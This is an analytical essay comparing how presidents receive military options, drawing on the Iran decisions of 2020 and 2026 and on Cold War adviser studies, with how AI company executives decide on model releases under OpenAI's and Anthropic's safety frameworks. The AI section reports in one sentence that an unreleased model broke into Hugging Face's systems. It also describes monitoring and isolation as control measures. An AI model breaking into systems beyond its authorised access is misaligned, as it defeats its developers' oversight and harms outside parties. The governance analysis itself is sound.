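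The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) supports parts of both accounts. Minutes after meeting Trump, Esper told reporters that they had discussed "other options", and the Pentagon and the CIA soon hurried to locate Soleimani. But the advisers had not expected the order. Officials may have listed the killing as a foil and started planning it seriously when Trump showed interest. The public evidence doesn't show which motive came first.

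They had some reason to expect a refusal, since George W. Bush and Obama had both rejected killing Soleimani as too provocative. Trump's own record was less clear. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the Pentagon offered him several ways to retaliate. The Iran Times (2022), drawing on Esper's memoir, reports that he wanted to hit a target worth more than the drone. Fortune (2019) reported that he then called off a strike after learning that it could kill 150 Iranians.

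An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, criticized policymakers for offering the option at all, which they may have done to push Trump toward a middle course. It also faulted Trump for reportedly choosing it with little preparation. Staff who expect a leader to reject an option have less reason to study its consequences. Esper said the Pentagon had laid out the consequences of every option, but the Times reported that Trump's choice immediately alarmed top officers, who feared retaliation against American troops. It is unclear whether Esper or Milley objected.

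### Trump holds off in January 2026

Six years later, Iran's government was violently suppressing the largest protests in its history, and Trump publicly promised the protesters help. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies showed him options for an attack. His advisers expected him to order one on the night of January 14, but he held off.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power*, a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than a dozen unnamed officials, gives several reasons. Iran had canceled 800 planned executions, and Arab governments were urging restraint. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Trump to wait because Israel was not ready for a counterattack. Much of the American fleet was in the Caribbean, where US forces had just captured Venezuela's president without losing anyone.

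A person close to the administration said a strike would clearly not have brought down the government, and called the decision "a cost-benefit analysis." According to a former official, Trump wanted operations like the one in Venezuela, and a strike on Iran looked messier. So Trump was able to refuse a set of military options when none promised a decisive result. Over the next few weeks, more American forces arrived in the region and Netanyahu came to Washington with a more hopeful forecast.

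### Netanyahu's presentation

On February 11, Netanyahu made his case to Trump in the Situation Room. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the fullest account of this meeting and the ones that followed. It draws on interviews for a book, and the people who described the private discussions spoke anonymously. The White House declined to comment.

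Netanyahu's team said that bombing could destroy Iran's ballistic missile program within weeks. They said Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil, and was unlikely to hit American interests in neighboring countries. They expected street protests to resume and suggested that Kurdish fighters could invade from Iraq. They also played a video of possible new leaders for Iran.

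When Trump's advisers asked about the risks, Netanyahu said waiting was riskier because Iran would build more missiles and better protect its nuclear program. His answer made the fallback of waiting look worse. Trump told him, "Sounds good to me."

American intelligence analysts checked the presentation overnight and divided it into four goals. They thought the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and cripple the country's ability to threaten its neighbors. They considered a popular uprising and a new secular government unrealistic. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the scenarios for regime change "farcical." General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Trump that the Israelis habitually "oversell."

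Trump's staff had examined the outside proposal quickly and skeptically, but because they judged each goal separately, he could keep the ones that passed. He said regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the other two goals. The analysts' verdict did not cover whether killing Khamenei and bombing the military would be worth a war if the government survived.

Netanyahu's assurances about Iran's response proved wrong. Iran closed the strait and repeatedly fired missiles and drones at neighboring countries that host American forces.

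### What Caine told Trump

Caine owed his position to Trump more than most chairmen owe theirs to a president. He had retired in December 2024 as a lieutenant general, and Trump brought him back and promoted him over 38 eligible four-star officers. Years earlier, he had impressed Trump by saying that the United States could defeat the Islamic State group much faster than others predicted.

Trump pressed Caine for weeks to develop a wide range of plans. By late February, the plans ranged from striking missile and nuclear sites to killing Iran's top leaders to force regime change, according to *Balancing act*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky based on interviews with 10 current and former officials. The officers therefore gave Trump options with different goals, which Obama had struggled to get in 2009.

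Caine warned Trump that a major campaign would drastically deplete American weapons, including the interceptors that shoot down missiles, and he saw no quick way to replace them. He also said that securing the Strait of Hormuz would be enormously difficult. *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026), written for the news agency AFP, collects other press reports that he warned of casualties, too little support from allies and a long war. In one Situation Room meeting, he could not predict the outcome of an operation to change the regime.

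Caine would not say whether Trump should attack, and repeated that his role was to present options with their risks and possible consequences. He seemed to some listeners to be arguing every side at once. According to the Times, he might warn about one part of the operation and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. Caine meant these as separate points, but Trump seemed to think the supply of bombs canceled out the warning.

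On February 23, Trump denied the reports that Caine opposed a war. He wrote that Caine, like everyone, would prefer to avoid one but thought it would be "something easily won." Trump may have sincerely misunderstood him, since Caine was confident about bombing Iran from the air. But Trump's account left out the warnings that officials say Caine had given. In 2009, a leak let the public read McChrystal's argument in his own words. Caine keeps his advice confidential, so in 2026 the public had to choose between Trump's summary and anonymous reports.

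### The last meeting before the war

Late in February, the United States and Israel learned that Khamenei would soon meet other leaders above ground, where aircraft could kill them all. Netanyahu urged Trump to act quickly. Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, who were negotiating with Iran, told Trump that they could probably reach some kind of agreement but that it would take months.

At the final Situation Room meeting on February 26, Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the planned sequence of attacks, and Trump then asked each person for an opinion. Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but said he would support it. Vance had argued for a more limited strike earlier, when he thought Trump was likely to act in some way. Once a big campaign seemed certain, he argued for overwhelming force so that it would end quickly.

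Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they should not attack if the goal was regime change, but could destroy Iran's missile program. He had privately preferred to keep up economic and diplomatic pressure, but he did not try to talk Trump out of the war. Hegseth said they would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now. Caine laid out the risks, gave no opinion and said the military would carry out an order.

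David Warrington, the White House counsel, said that if Israel was going to attack anyway, the United States should too. The Israeli leader proposing the war could start it alone, so American officials could not assume that refusing would prevent it.

The meeting left out the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with an oil crisis, and the director of national intelligence. Caine told Trump he had until four o'clock the next afternoon to decide. Trump approved the attack 22 minutes before the deadline, and the bombing began on February 28.

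Several advisers said Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks earlier. If so, the meeting settled little beyond the timing, much like Bush's 2006 visit to the Tank. Trump expected a quick war and assumed Iran would give in before it closed the strait.

### More options, fewer decisions

Trump kept receiving plans for larger attacks after the first campaign. In May, during a ceasefire, he announced he was suspending strikes planned for the next day and said he had been "an hour away" from ordering them. Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* cites American officials who said he had not decided to strike.

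American strikes resumed in June, after talks stalled. On July 14, Trump and his advisers discussed an offensive much wider than the strikes then under way around the strait, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes*. That day he publicly threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges. By late July he seemed ready to approve a "massive" operation, but he backed away.

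Caine and others had feared that plan would escalate the war. One person told CNN that parts of Central Command were its only American supporters. CNN's three anonymous sources also said that Caine was privately looking for an "off-ramp", according to Ynet's *Trump's top general seeks Iran war 'off-ramp' as US military options narrow* (2026). He doubted that bombing alone would force Iran to accept Trump's terms, and Trump did not want to send ground troops. Caine's spokesman rejected anonymous descriptions of his private conversations, but Caine had publicly told Congress that "airpower has its limits."

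| 2026 | Military options | What foreign leaders urged | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Strikes during the protests | Arab governments and Israel asked him to hold off | Held off |
| February | A large campaign against Iran's leaders and armed forces | Israel pressed for a quick attack | Approved it |
| May | Renewed strikes | Gulf leaders asked for more talks | Held off |
| Late July | A much larger round of strikes | Israel favored escalation, while regional allies feared for their energy facilities | Backed away |
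| October and November | A renewed campaign | Israel pressed for strikes after the US elections | Had not ordered one by December 4 |

No American officer controlled the advice Trump got from foreign leaders, who did not always push for war. Trump held back each time Arab or Gulf governments warned him about retaliation. The warnings may have worked partly because these governments were describing damage to their own countries. But American munitions stocks were also shrinking and Trump had other reasons for restraint, so the table can't show how much the warnings mattered.

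On October 29, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, briefed Trump at the White House, with Caine and Hegseth present. Cooper rarely briefs him in person. He brought updated options for resuming strikes, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in Al-Monitor's *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on Iran strike options* (2026). Earlier that month, Central Command had sent the White House plans for a more intense campaign. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat whom the military had briefed on some of the planning, called it "insane."

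The same day, officials told Trump he had only a narrow window for a new campaign before the next Congress took office in January, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Faces Iran Decision Before New Congress* (2026). Like Netanyahu's argument in February, the warning made waiting look risky. A few days later, Trump said he was in no rush.

By November 5, Trump was considering three options, according to *Trump meets with national security team, says Iran war decision coming "soon"* (Ravid, 2026). He could launch new strikes, continue the severe economic pressure on Iran, or accept a deal with significant concessions. Economic pressure was the middle option. It was also the fallback, because a naval blockade was already in place and Trump could continue it without making a new decision.

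The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) reported on November 19 that 23 Americans had died in the war and that the Senate had rejected a war-powers resolution by 51 votes to 48. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that, as of December 4, the blockade continued and Trump was arguing that he needed neither new attacks nor a deal. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own strikes. Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and American forces were still destroying Iranian drones sent to lay mines there.

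### Should a chairman recommend?

Caine's supporters say he is doing the job properly. Trump won the election, so he decides whether a war is worth fighting, and an officer who campaigns against it takes over part of that decision. This fits Feaver's view that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. Caine's spokesman says he gives the president a full range of options and the risks of each, and does not advocate a single course of action.

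Caine's caution may also have kept him influential. Milley often clashed openly with Trump during Trump's first term, and Trump later had Hegseth withdraw Milley's security detail. Hegseth has forced out several senior officers, including two Joint Staff directors whom Caine tried to protect. Caine has kept Trump's trust, and in 2025 he used it to recommend winding down an expensive campaign against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. Trump announced a ceasefire soon afterward.

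But this example also weakens the case for his silence on Iran, because it shows he can recommend a course without losing his job or taking over the decision. Recommending is also normal practice. In the Washington Examiner's *Milley denies ever advocating attack on Iran* (2023), Milley says the chiefs usually present courses of action with their costs and risks, "and we make recommendations." He adds that he never recommended attacking Iran.

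A list of risks is easier to set aside than a recommendation, because the listener decides how much each risk counts. Trump heard that interceptors would run short and that bombs were plentiful, and combined the two points himself. Someone familiar with Caine's conversations told CNN that Caine was "definitely pulling punches" with Trump compared with what he told other officers. Some of Caine's colleagues believed he thought the war was a terrible idea, but he never told Trump so directly.

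A plain warning from Caine might not have stopped the war, since Vance told Trump outright that it was a bad idea and Trump went ahead. But Trump trusted Caine on military matters, and a clear statement that the risks outweighed the likely gains would have been harder to mistake for confidence. Caine could have given that judgment in private and then carried out whatever Trump ordered.

By the summer, Caine was also holding side talks with Vance, Rubio and Ratcliffe so that they would agree on the limits of the military options before they met Trump. This may have made the warnings harder to ignore, but it could also hide disagreements from the president.

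Seth Cropsey makes nearly the opposite complaint in the Yorktown Institute's *The President's Military Options Are Dangerously Limited*. He blames the failure to achieve American goals in Iran partly on a military culture that tries to set policy. He thinks it is dangerous to rely on Caine as the only official source of military advice, because a chairman can present policy preferences as military judgment, so he wants the president to hear from several senior officers. Cropsey also expects officers to say which course they consider most workable, so Caine's reticence would not satisfy him either.

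The reporting only weakly supports the charge that officers withheld options. Trump had a wide range of options in February, and the plan that Caine distrusted in July still reached the president. Al-Monitor's *US military options narrow as Trump calls off Iran strikes* (2026) attributes the shortage of good choices that August to the danger of major Iranian retaliation across the region. Trump had also narrowed the list by ruling out ground troops.

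Cropsey's case for hearing from more than one military adviser is stronger. Other members of the Joint Chiefs could advise Trump independently, as Cartwright did for Obama, but they are less likely to do so after watching Hegseth force out officers who disagreed with him.

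## What studies of many decisions find about advisers' influence

A dispute like the 2009 Afghanistan review can show how officers influence a president, but not how often they do. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many decisions. Most of these decisions are from the Cold War, because the government has declassified many of the records from that period. The researchers have recorded what advisers told presidents, how aggressive the advice was, and what the presidents then decided.

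### What each department brings to a crisis

Graham Allison, the political scientist who wrote about the proposed air strike on Cuba, popularized the rule that "where you stand depends on where you sit." By this rule, diplomats would recommend diplomacy and Pentagon officials would recommend force, because that gives their own department the bigger role.

Another political scientist tested the rule on 61 cases, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, in which presidents considered using force abroad. The evidence came from 382 documents with 176 speakers, all either memos to the president or records of meetings he attended. A computer program sorted the advice into military and political. Military advice covered the enemy's capabilities and the quality and location of its forces. Political advice covered how united the enemy was at home, how determined it was, and whether winning battles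 would bring the result the United States wanted. The researcher sorted 475 passages by hand to train the program, which agreed with the hand sorting 88 percent of the time in tests.

State Department officials talked about politics more than other advisers did. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Pentagon officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbors, while State Department officials discussed how the Soviet Union and North Korea might react. On a scale from 0 (purely military) to 1 (purely political), the Pentagon's advice scored 0.35 and the State Department's 0.89.

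State Department officials also expressed more doubt than other advisers. Words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" made up 5.6 percent of what they said, compared with 5.0 percent for the others. That gap is small, and its margin of error almost includes zero. The gap was about three times as large between State Department officials talking about politics and Pentagon officials talking about military matters.

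Defense officials are probably more confident than diplomats because an enemy's tanks are easier to observe than its people's loyalties. Before American troops went into the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the country, while a State Department official warned that nobody knew which side the troops outside the capital would take. A president who trusts the more confident adviser may therefore give too much weight to what is easiest to count.

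A president who leaves a department out also loses its expertise. George W. Bush's administration limited the State Department's role in planning the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the administration badly misjudged how Iraqis would receive the troops. Bush reportedly asked "why aren't they cheering?" as he watched people in Basra react to the soldiers' arrival.

Allison's rule did much worse at predicting how strongly the advice favored force. Civilian leaders at the State and Defense departments took similar positions in nearly half the crises. Defense was more aggressive in 30 percent and State in 25 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individuals also switched sides. In 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of bombing Cambodia and Secretary of State William Rogers opposed it. Three years later, Rogers accepted B-52 raids on industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong,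 and Laird opposed them.

The comparison of hawkishness left out military officers, partly because their combat experience and concern about casualties could affect their advice in different ways. It therefore can't show whether generals are more hawkish than civilians.

### Hawkish advisers and aggressive decisions

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, asked whether advisers' personal attitudes toward force affect what presidents decide. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal National Security Council meetings and the rest were informal. The records contain more than 100,000 remarks by 1,134 people.

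The researchers could not ask most of these people what they thought about using force, so they estimated their views from their backgrounds. They used Cold War surveys that had asked American foreign policy leaders about matters such as containing communism by force. With a statistical model, they estimated how the answers varied with party, age, education, and military or diplomatic experience, then gave every participant a score based on the same kinds of facts. The score reflects what people with a similar background tended to believe, so it will be wrong for anyone whose views were unusual for their background.

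Presidents used the meetings to consult their advisers. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' remarks asked for information or advice, and participants disagreed with one another in 64 percent of the meetings. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th percentile.

The researchers then identified 950 decisions about American adversaries. They classified 702 as conflictual, which ranged from threats to the use of force, and 248 as cooperative. They compared these decisions with the average hawkishness of the advisers in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more. Moving from the most dovish group to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions. A more typical change in who attended would have made less difference.

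The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, but the data cover only eight presidents, so one unusual president could hide a real pattern. Eisenhower's administration accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions.

Military officers had a less obvious effect than their reputation might suggest. In the published model, each extra participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14 percent more conflictual decisions, and each extra participant from an intelligence agency with about 38 percent more. An extra military participant made no clear difference to the number of conflictual decisions, but was associated with a larger surplus of conflictual over cooperative ones. Attendance also depends on the subject, since a president who is considering bombing a country will invite people with relevant expertise.

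That problem affects the main result too. A president who already wants to act aggressively might invite hawks and let them do most of the talking. Jost and colleagues tried to rule this out by accounting for each meeting's subject and comparing meetings under the same president. They also found that the hawkishness of the council's regular members, measured without using the meetings, still predicted how often the United States got into military disputes. These checks make it less likely that presidents were choosing advisers to support decisions they had already made, but only an experiment could rule that out.

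The two studies share an author, and their results are consistent. Hawkish advisers seem to push decisions toward conflict, but an adviser's department is a poor predictor of hawkishness. Alexander Haig and Cyrus Vance both ran the State Department, but Haig scored as much more hawkish.

Advisers' attitudes also affected which facts they brought up. The most hawkish advisers devoted a smaller share of their remarks to diplomacy than the most dovish did, and the gap was about 73 percent of the average share. So a president can hear from every department and still get a one-sided picture if they all send hawks.

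### When officers' advice prevails

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, Betts compared military and civilian advice in 20 decisions on whether to intervene and 10 on whether to escalate.

Officers may have more influence when they oppose using force than when they favor it. A president who uses force over their objections needs them to carry out a plan they think will fail, but a president who rejects their advice to fight does not. Bosnia fits this pattern, as does Johnson's choice in 1964 of something milder than the bombing the chiefs wanted.

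*Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989) examined occasions since 1973 when presidents considered using force. It found that military officers had considerable influence but were neither the most warlike nor the most powerful of the presidents' advisers.

American officers' caution may depend on the system they work in. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, found that states under military rule started significantly more armed conflicts than states under civilian control. This counts against the idea that military training alone makes people reluctant to fight, but it is little evidence about advice, because officers who rule a country are in a different position from officers who advise its leader.

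Officers can also influence a decision after they lose the argument. Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, sort the tactics of military dissent by how they affect leaders' decisions, whom they target and what they aim to achieve. In a "slow roll," for example, officers carry out an order so slowly that it has little effect. Some tactics, such as a public warning, make a decision politically harder for the leader without giving the leader new information.

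Related research traces American officers' resistance to the humanitarian missions of the 1990s, the war on drugs, and the 2009 troop increase in Afghanistan, which they thought was too small. Their resistance did little to stop the counter-drug mission from growing. The military's funding for that work rose from $4.9 million in 1982 to about $1.2 billion in 1992.

### Deferring when other experts are available

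If presidents defer to officers because nobody else has the information, they should defer less when they have other experts to ask. Friend and Weiner (2022), in *Principals with Agency*, tested this by comparing policy on special operations, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons.

Special operations forces are small units trained for missions such as hostage rescues and raids. Most of what civilians knew about them came from the military, and both Ronald Reagan's and George W. Bush's administrations eventually gave them a larger and more independent role, as one would expect if the military's influence came from its control of information. But the military was divided. Senior commanders wanted these forces to support regular troops, while the special operators wanted their own missions, so civilians had to decide which officers to believe. The special operators won over Congress, which created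 a separate command for them in the 1980s despite the defense secretary's objections.

Presidents had more experts to choose from on cyber policy, because private companies and civilian agencies knew a great deal about computer networks. Bush's 2003 strategy concentrated on protecting those networks. In 2006, the Joint Staff described cyberspace as a place for military operations and stressed the benefits of attacking. Obama also began with a defensive policy, but in 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed equipment at Iranian nuclear sites. Investigators attribute it to the United States and Israel, though the US government has never accepted responsibility. By the end of Obama's presidency, the military was openly conducting cyberattacks against the Islamic State group.

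This case separates the two explanations less clearly than it seems to. Civilian experts knew how to defend a network, but the military and intelligence agencies knew much more about attacking one and kept most of that knowledge secret. Foreign governments were also becoming more aggressive online, and Obama may have changed his mind for that reason.

Nuclear policy is the best test. In 2009, Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, and he had civilian advisers and outside experts who wanted large changes. From 2011, his administration reviewed how many warheads the United States needed. After their experience with the Afghanistan options, National Security Council staff chose the warhead numbers themselves this time and asked the military how each would affect targeting.

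The Joint Staff was reluctant, but its analysis eventually showed that the United States could cover all the necessary targets with fewer warheads than its treaty with Russia allowed. The service chiefs and the head of the nuclear forces said they would publicly support cuts only if Russia made similar ones. Obama made no further cuts. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Obama feared that if he defied the chiefs, he would lose their support on other policies.

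In this case the White House had written the options, and the military's estimate supported what Obama wanted. He still held back, so a lack of information can't be the main reason he did. His fear of losing the chiefs' support is a better explanation, although insisting that Russia also make cuts was a reasonable bargaining position in its own right.

Obama tried again in 2016, when he considered reducing the number of land-based missiles and promising never to use nuclear weapons first. He did neither, though in this case he was deferring at least as much to his cabinet as to his officers. The secretaries of state, defense and energy opposed the promise, and allies worried about it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs played a minor role in the crucial meeting.

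Civilians ended up accepting military preferences on all three policies, so access to other experts doesn't guarantee independence. But these cases can't show that access makes no difference, because that would require comparing how often presidents overrule officers with and without such experts. Friend and Weiner acknowledge that they ruled out a lack of alternative expertise as the cause in these cases, but did not prove that civilians deferred because overruling the military would have damaged them politically. They also suggest that civilians may defer because they trust the military and want to spend their time on something else, or because an organization with a strong sense of mission argues more persuasively.

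### Information or political cost?

The two main explanations for deference make different predictions.

| | If presidents lack information | If presidents fear the political cost |
|---|---|---|
| They defer most when | Only officers can supply or check the estimates | Officers' opposition is likely to become public |
| Independent experts | Make deference less likely | Change little unless the public trusts them too |
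| Secrecy | Increases deference, because fewer people can check the estimates | Reduces deference, unless a leak is likely |
| The military's popularity | Makes little difference | Increases deference |
| What would help a president | More staff, time and access to data | Support from other officers, or a deal with those who object |

Research on public opinion gives the political explanation some support. Polls show that over two decades Americans became more inclined to trust the military over civilian leaders on using force. Payne cites a loss of up to 7 percent in public support, which could matter in a close vote in Congress but would rarely ruin a popular president. Politicians may fear a larger loss, since there is evidence that they overestimate how much military endorsements help them.

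Bush publicly deferred to Casey until after the 2006 elections, which also fits the political explanation, although he needed outside expertise to turn his preference into a plan.

Obama's decision on Afghanistan is harder to classify. He could not check the officers' judgment on the 20,000-troop option, and the leak of McChrystal's assessment had made it politically risky to overrule them. Both explanations predict that he would defer, so the outcome isn't evidence for one over the other.

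Stuxnet raises a problem for the political explanation. The operation was secret, so Obama could have refused it without a public fight. A leak was still possible, and he may have worried about looking weak if Iran's nuclear program advanced. But he may also have approved it because he thought it would work.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. An independent expert might convince a president that an estimate is too high, but the president must still convince Congress and the public, who may never see the analysis. In the nuclear review, better information let Obama disagree with the chiefs in private but didn't make it politically easier to do so in public. If the decision had been secret and nobody had expected it to leak, the same information might have been enough for him to reject their advice.

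Friend and Weiner conclude that reformers should pay more attention to the military's political influence and less to giving civilians new sources of advice. The nuclear review supports the first recommendation. The second goes further than the evidence, because other experts clearly affected what Obama knew, and in other cases a president who knew less would not have realized there was anything to disagree about.

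### What the records leave out

China and the World Program's *The Role of Advisors* (2025) summarizes a later chapter by Jost and the same three colleagues. It describes three ways advisers influence a crisis: they give advice, control the agenda and apply political pressure. Leaders also design the process to limit advisers' influence. The large studies of meetings mostly capture the advice, because they begin when people start talking, and by then someone has usually written the list of options.

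Jost and colleagues recognize this gap and say that advisers' influence may depend on what they did before the meeting. For example, a staff that had already dropped an option could seem neutral in the transcript, because nobody at the meeting would argue about that option.

Neil Snyder (2025) comes closer to measuring agendas by collecting every issue that presidents discussed at formal National Security Council meetings from 1947 to 1993. The council took up more issues when there were more international crises, but meetings that dealt with a crisis covered fewer other matters. This second finding fits Aghion and Tirole's point about overloaded superiors.

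Counts of council business record which issues came up, but they can't show who chose the options a president saw or why. Harry Truman's council met 25 times during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and 1949, and 16 of those meetings dealt with Berlin. Snyder's article recounts that four days into the blockade, before the council had formally discussed it, the secretaries of state and defense gave Truman three choices: withdraw, continue supplying the city by air, or prepare for war. Truman decided to stay, and the airlift, the middle option, continued. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, had recommended sending an armed convoy by road.

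The surviving records are also selective. The Pentagon and the CIA declassify documents more slowly than the State Department, and some crises left far more paper than others. The study of 61 crises had over 20,000 words on the Cuban missile crisis but little more than 1,000 on a 1978 conflict in Zaire. The study checked presidential libraries for missing documents and found few signs of large gaps, but it could not check papers that are still secret.

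The records in the two largest studies of advice end in 1980 or 1988, so they mostly describe the system before the Goldwater-Nichols Act strengthened the chairman. The studies' results may not apply to a chairman with as much individual influence as Powell or Mullen had.

Case studies cover more recent decisions in more detail, but historians tend to choose decisions that caused a fight. Obama's review is famous partly because he complained about his options and people told Woodward about it. Suppose officers narrow the choices in 40 of 100 decisions, and presidents notice and complain in only four. Historians would know about those four but not how many others there were. The other 36 would include the officers' most successful attempts, in which the president never suspected that options had been left out.

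The Pentagon Papers avoid part of this problem because they preserve successive drafts of the Vietnam options, which show changes that Johnson may never have seen. Researchers would need similar drafts from many decisions, including decisions nobody complained about, to learn how often staff narrow a president's choices.

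## AI companies: executives deciding on a release from options their developers prepared

Executives at AI companies are in a position somewhat like the president's. They have the formal authority to release a new model, but they rely on the staff who built and tested it to tell them how dangerous it is. Their release options are full release, restricted access, added safeguards, delay and no release.

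OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, publish rules for preparing this decision. Because the companies wrote these rules themselves, the rules are better evidence of the intended procedure than of what happens in the last week before a launch.

### How OpenAI prepares a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on severe risks from AI models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development.

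At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The group is made up of leaders from across the company. Top executives can approve or reject its recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

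According to OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. But to use that power, directors have to know which test results to ask about, and they rely on the executives they oversee for that information.

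OpenAI is now revising this system. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was doing so because one unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, called Astra, seemed close to the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to a new stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave safely. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

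In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside groups also test the most capable models. By then the company has much better evidence about how the model behaves, but employees may have come to depend on it, which would make holding it back more awkward.

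The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short. Delay and no release are therefore possible, but they result from a failed review. The group's task is to judge whether the model is safe enough to deploy, which is narrower than weighing the benefits and drawbacks of three more months of testing or a release to vetted users only.

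OpenAI also wants to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Airlines and nuclear plants already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that OpenAI should have structured safety documents before it continues any large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior.

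A safety case makes its assumptions easier to check, but developers write it to support one conclusion. Unless someone else writes the case for waiting, executives will receive only one carefully developed option, much as the White House does when military planners have time to finish only the plan they prefer.

Outsiders could help with this. OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules for disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the program falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give such assessors the same access as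 employees.

### How Anthropic prepares a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The current version, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires the company to publish Risk Reports describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. The reports also explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks.

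Anthropic therefore has to make an argument about benefits as well as dangers, which brings its Risk Reports closer to a full comparison than a pass-or-fail test would be. But each Risk Report covers many models at once, so it shows directors the company's overall risk and may contain less about the options for a particular release.

The company writes the reports and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, has been able to request a review itself, and has received regular briefings. The reviews give the trust a source of information other than the executives, although its briefings still come from the company.

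Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision to deploy a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust before the release.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. In April, Anthropic amended the policy to clarify that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

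Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the design principle of the new version and says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is milder, concluding that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow, and that the change's effect depends on how Anthropic and its competitors act.

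The change affects the options executives see, because under a flexible policy someone at the company has to propose holding a model back and defend the proposal. Under a fixed rule, a model that crosses a threshold without the required protections stays unreleased unless someone changes the rule.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Staff and automated systems, with outside testers for the most capable models | Staff and automated systems, with outsiders who earn rewards for finding flaws |
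| Who writes the report | Staff | Staff, with outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | The Risk Report gives the company's case that benefits justify risks |
| Who decides | Top executives | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy |
| What the board sees | Briefings from executives on major releases | The decision and its evidence, under the 2024 policy |
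| Delay or no release | Possible if the evidence falls short | The company is free to pause |

### Hurried tests and missing information

In 2025, reports appeared that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

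Heidecke's reply is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, because it can repeat thousands of them overnight. The reply is less convincing for finding dangers nobody has thought of yet, which can take skilled people weeks of experimenting. An executive who receives a finished report can't easily tell what the testers would have found with more time.

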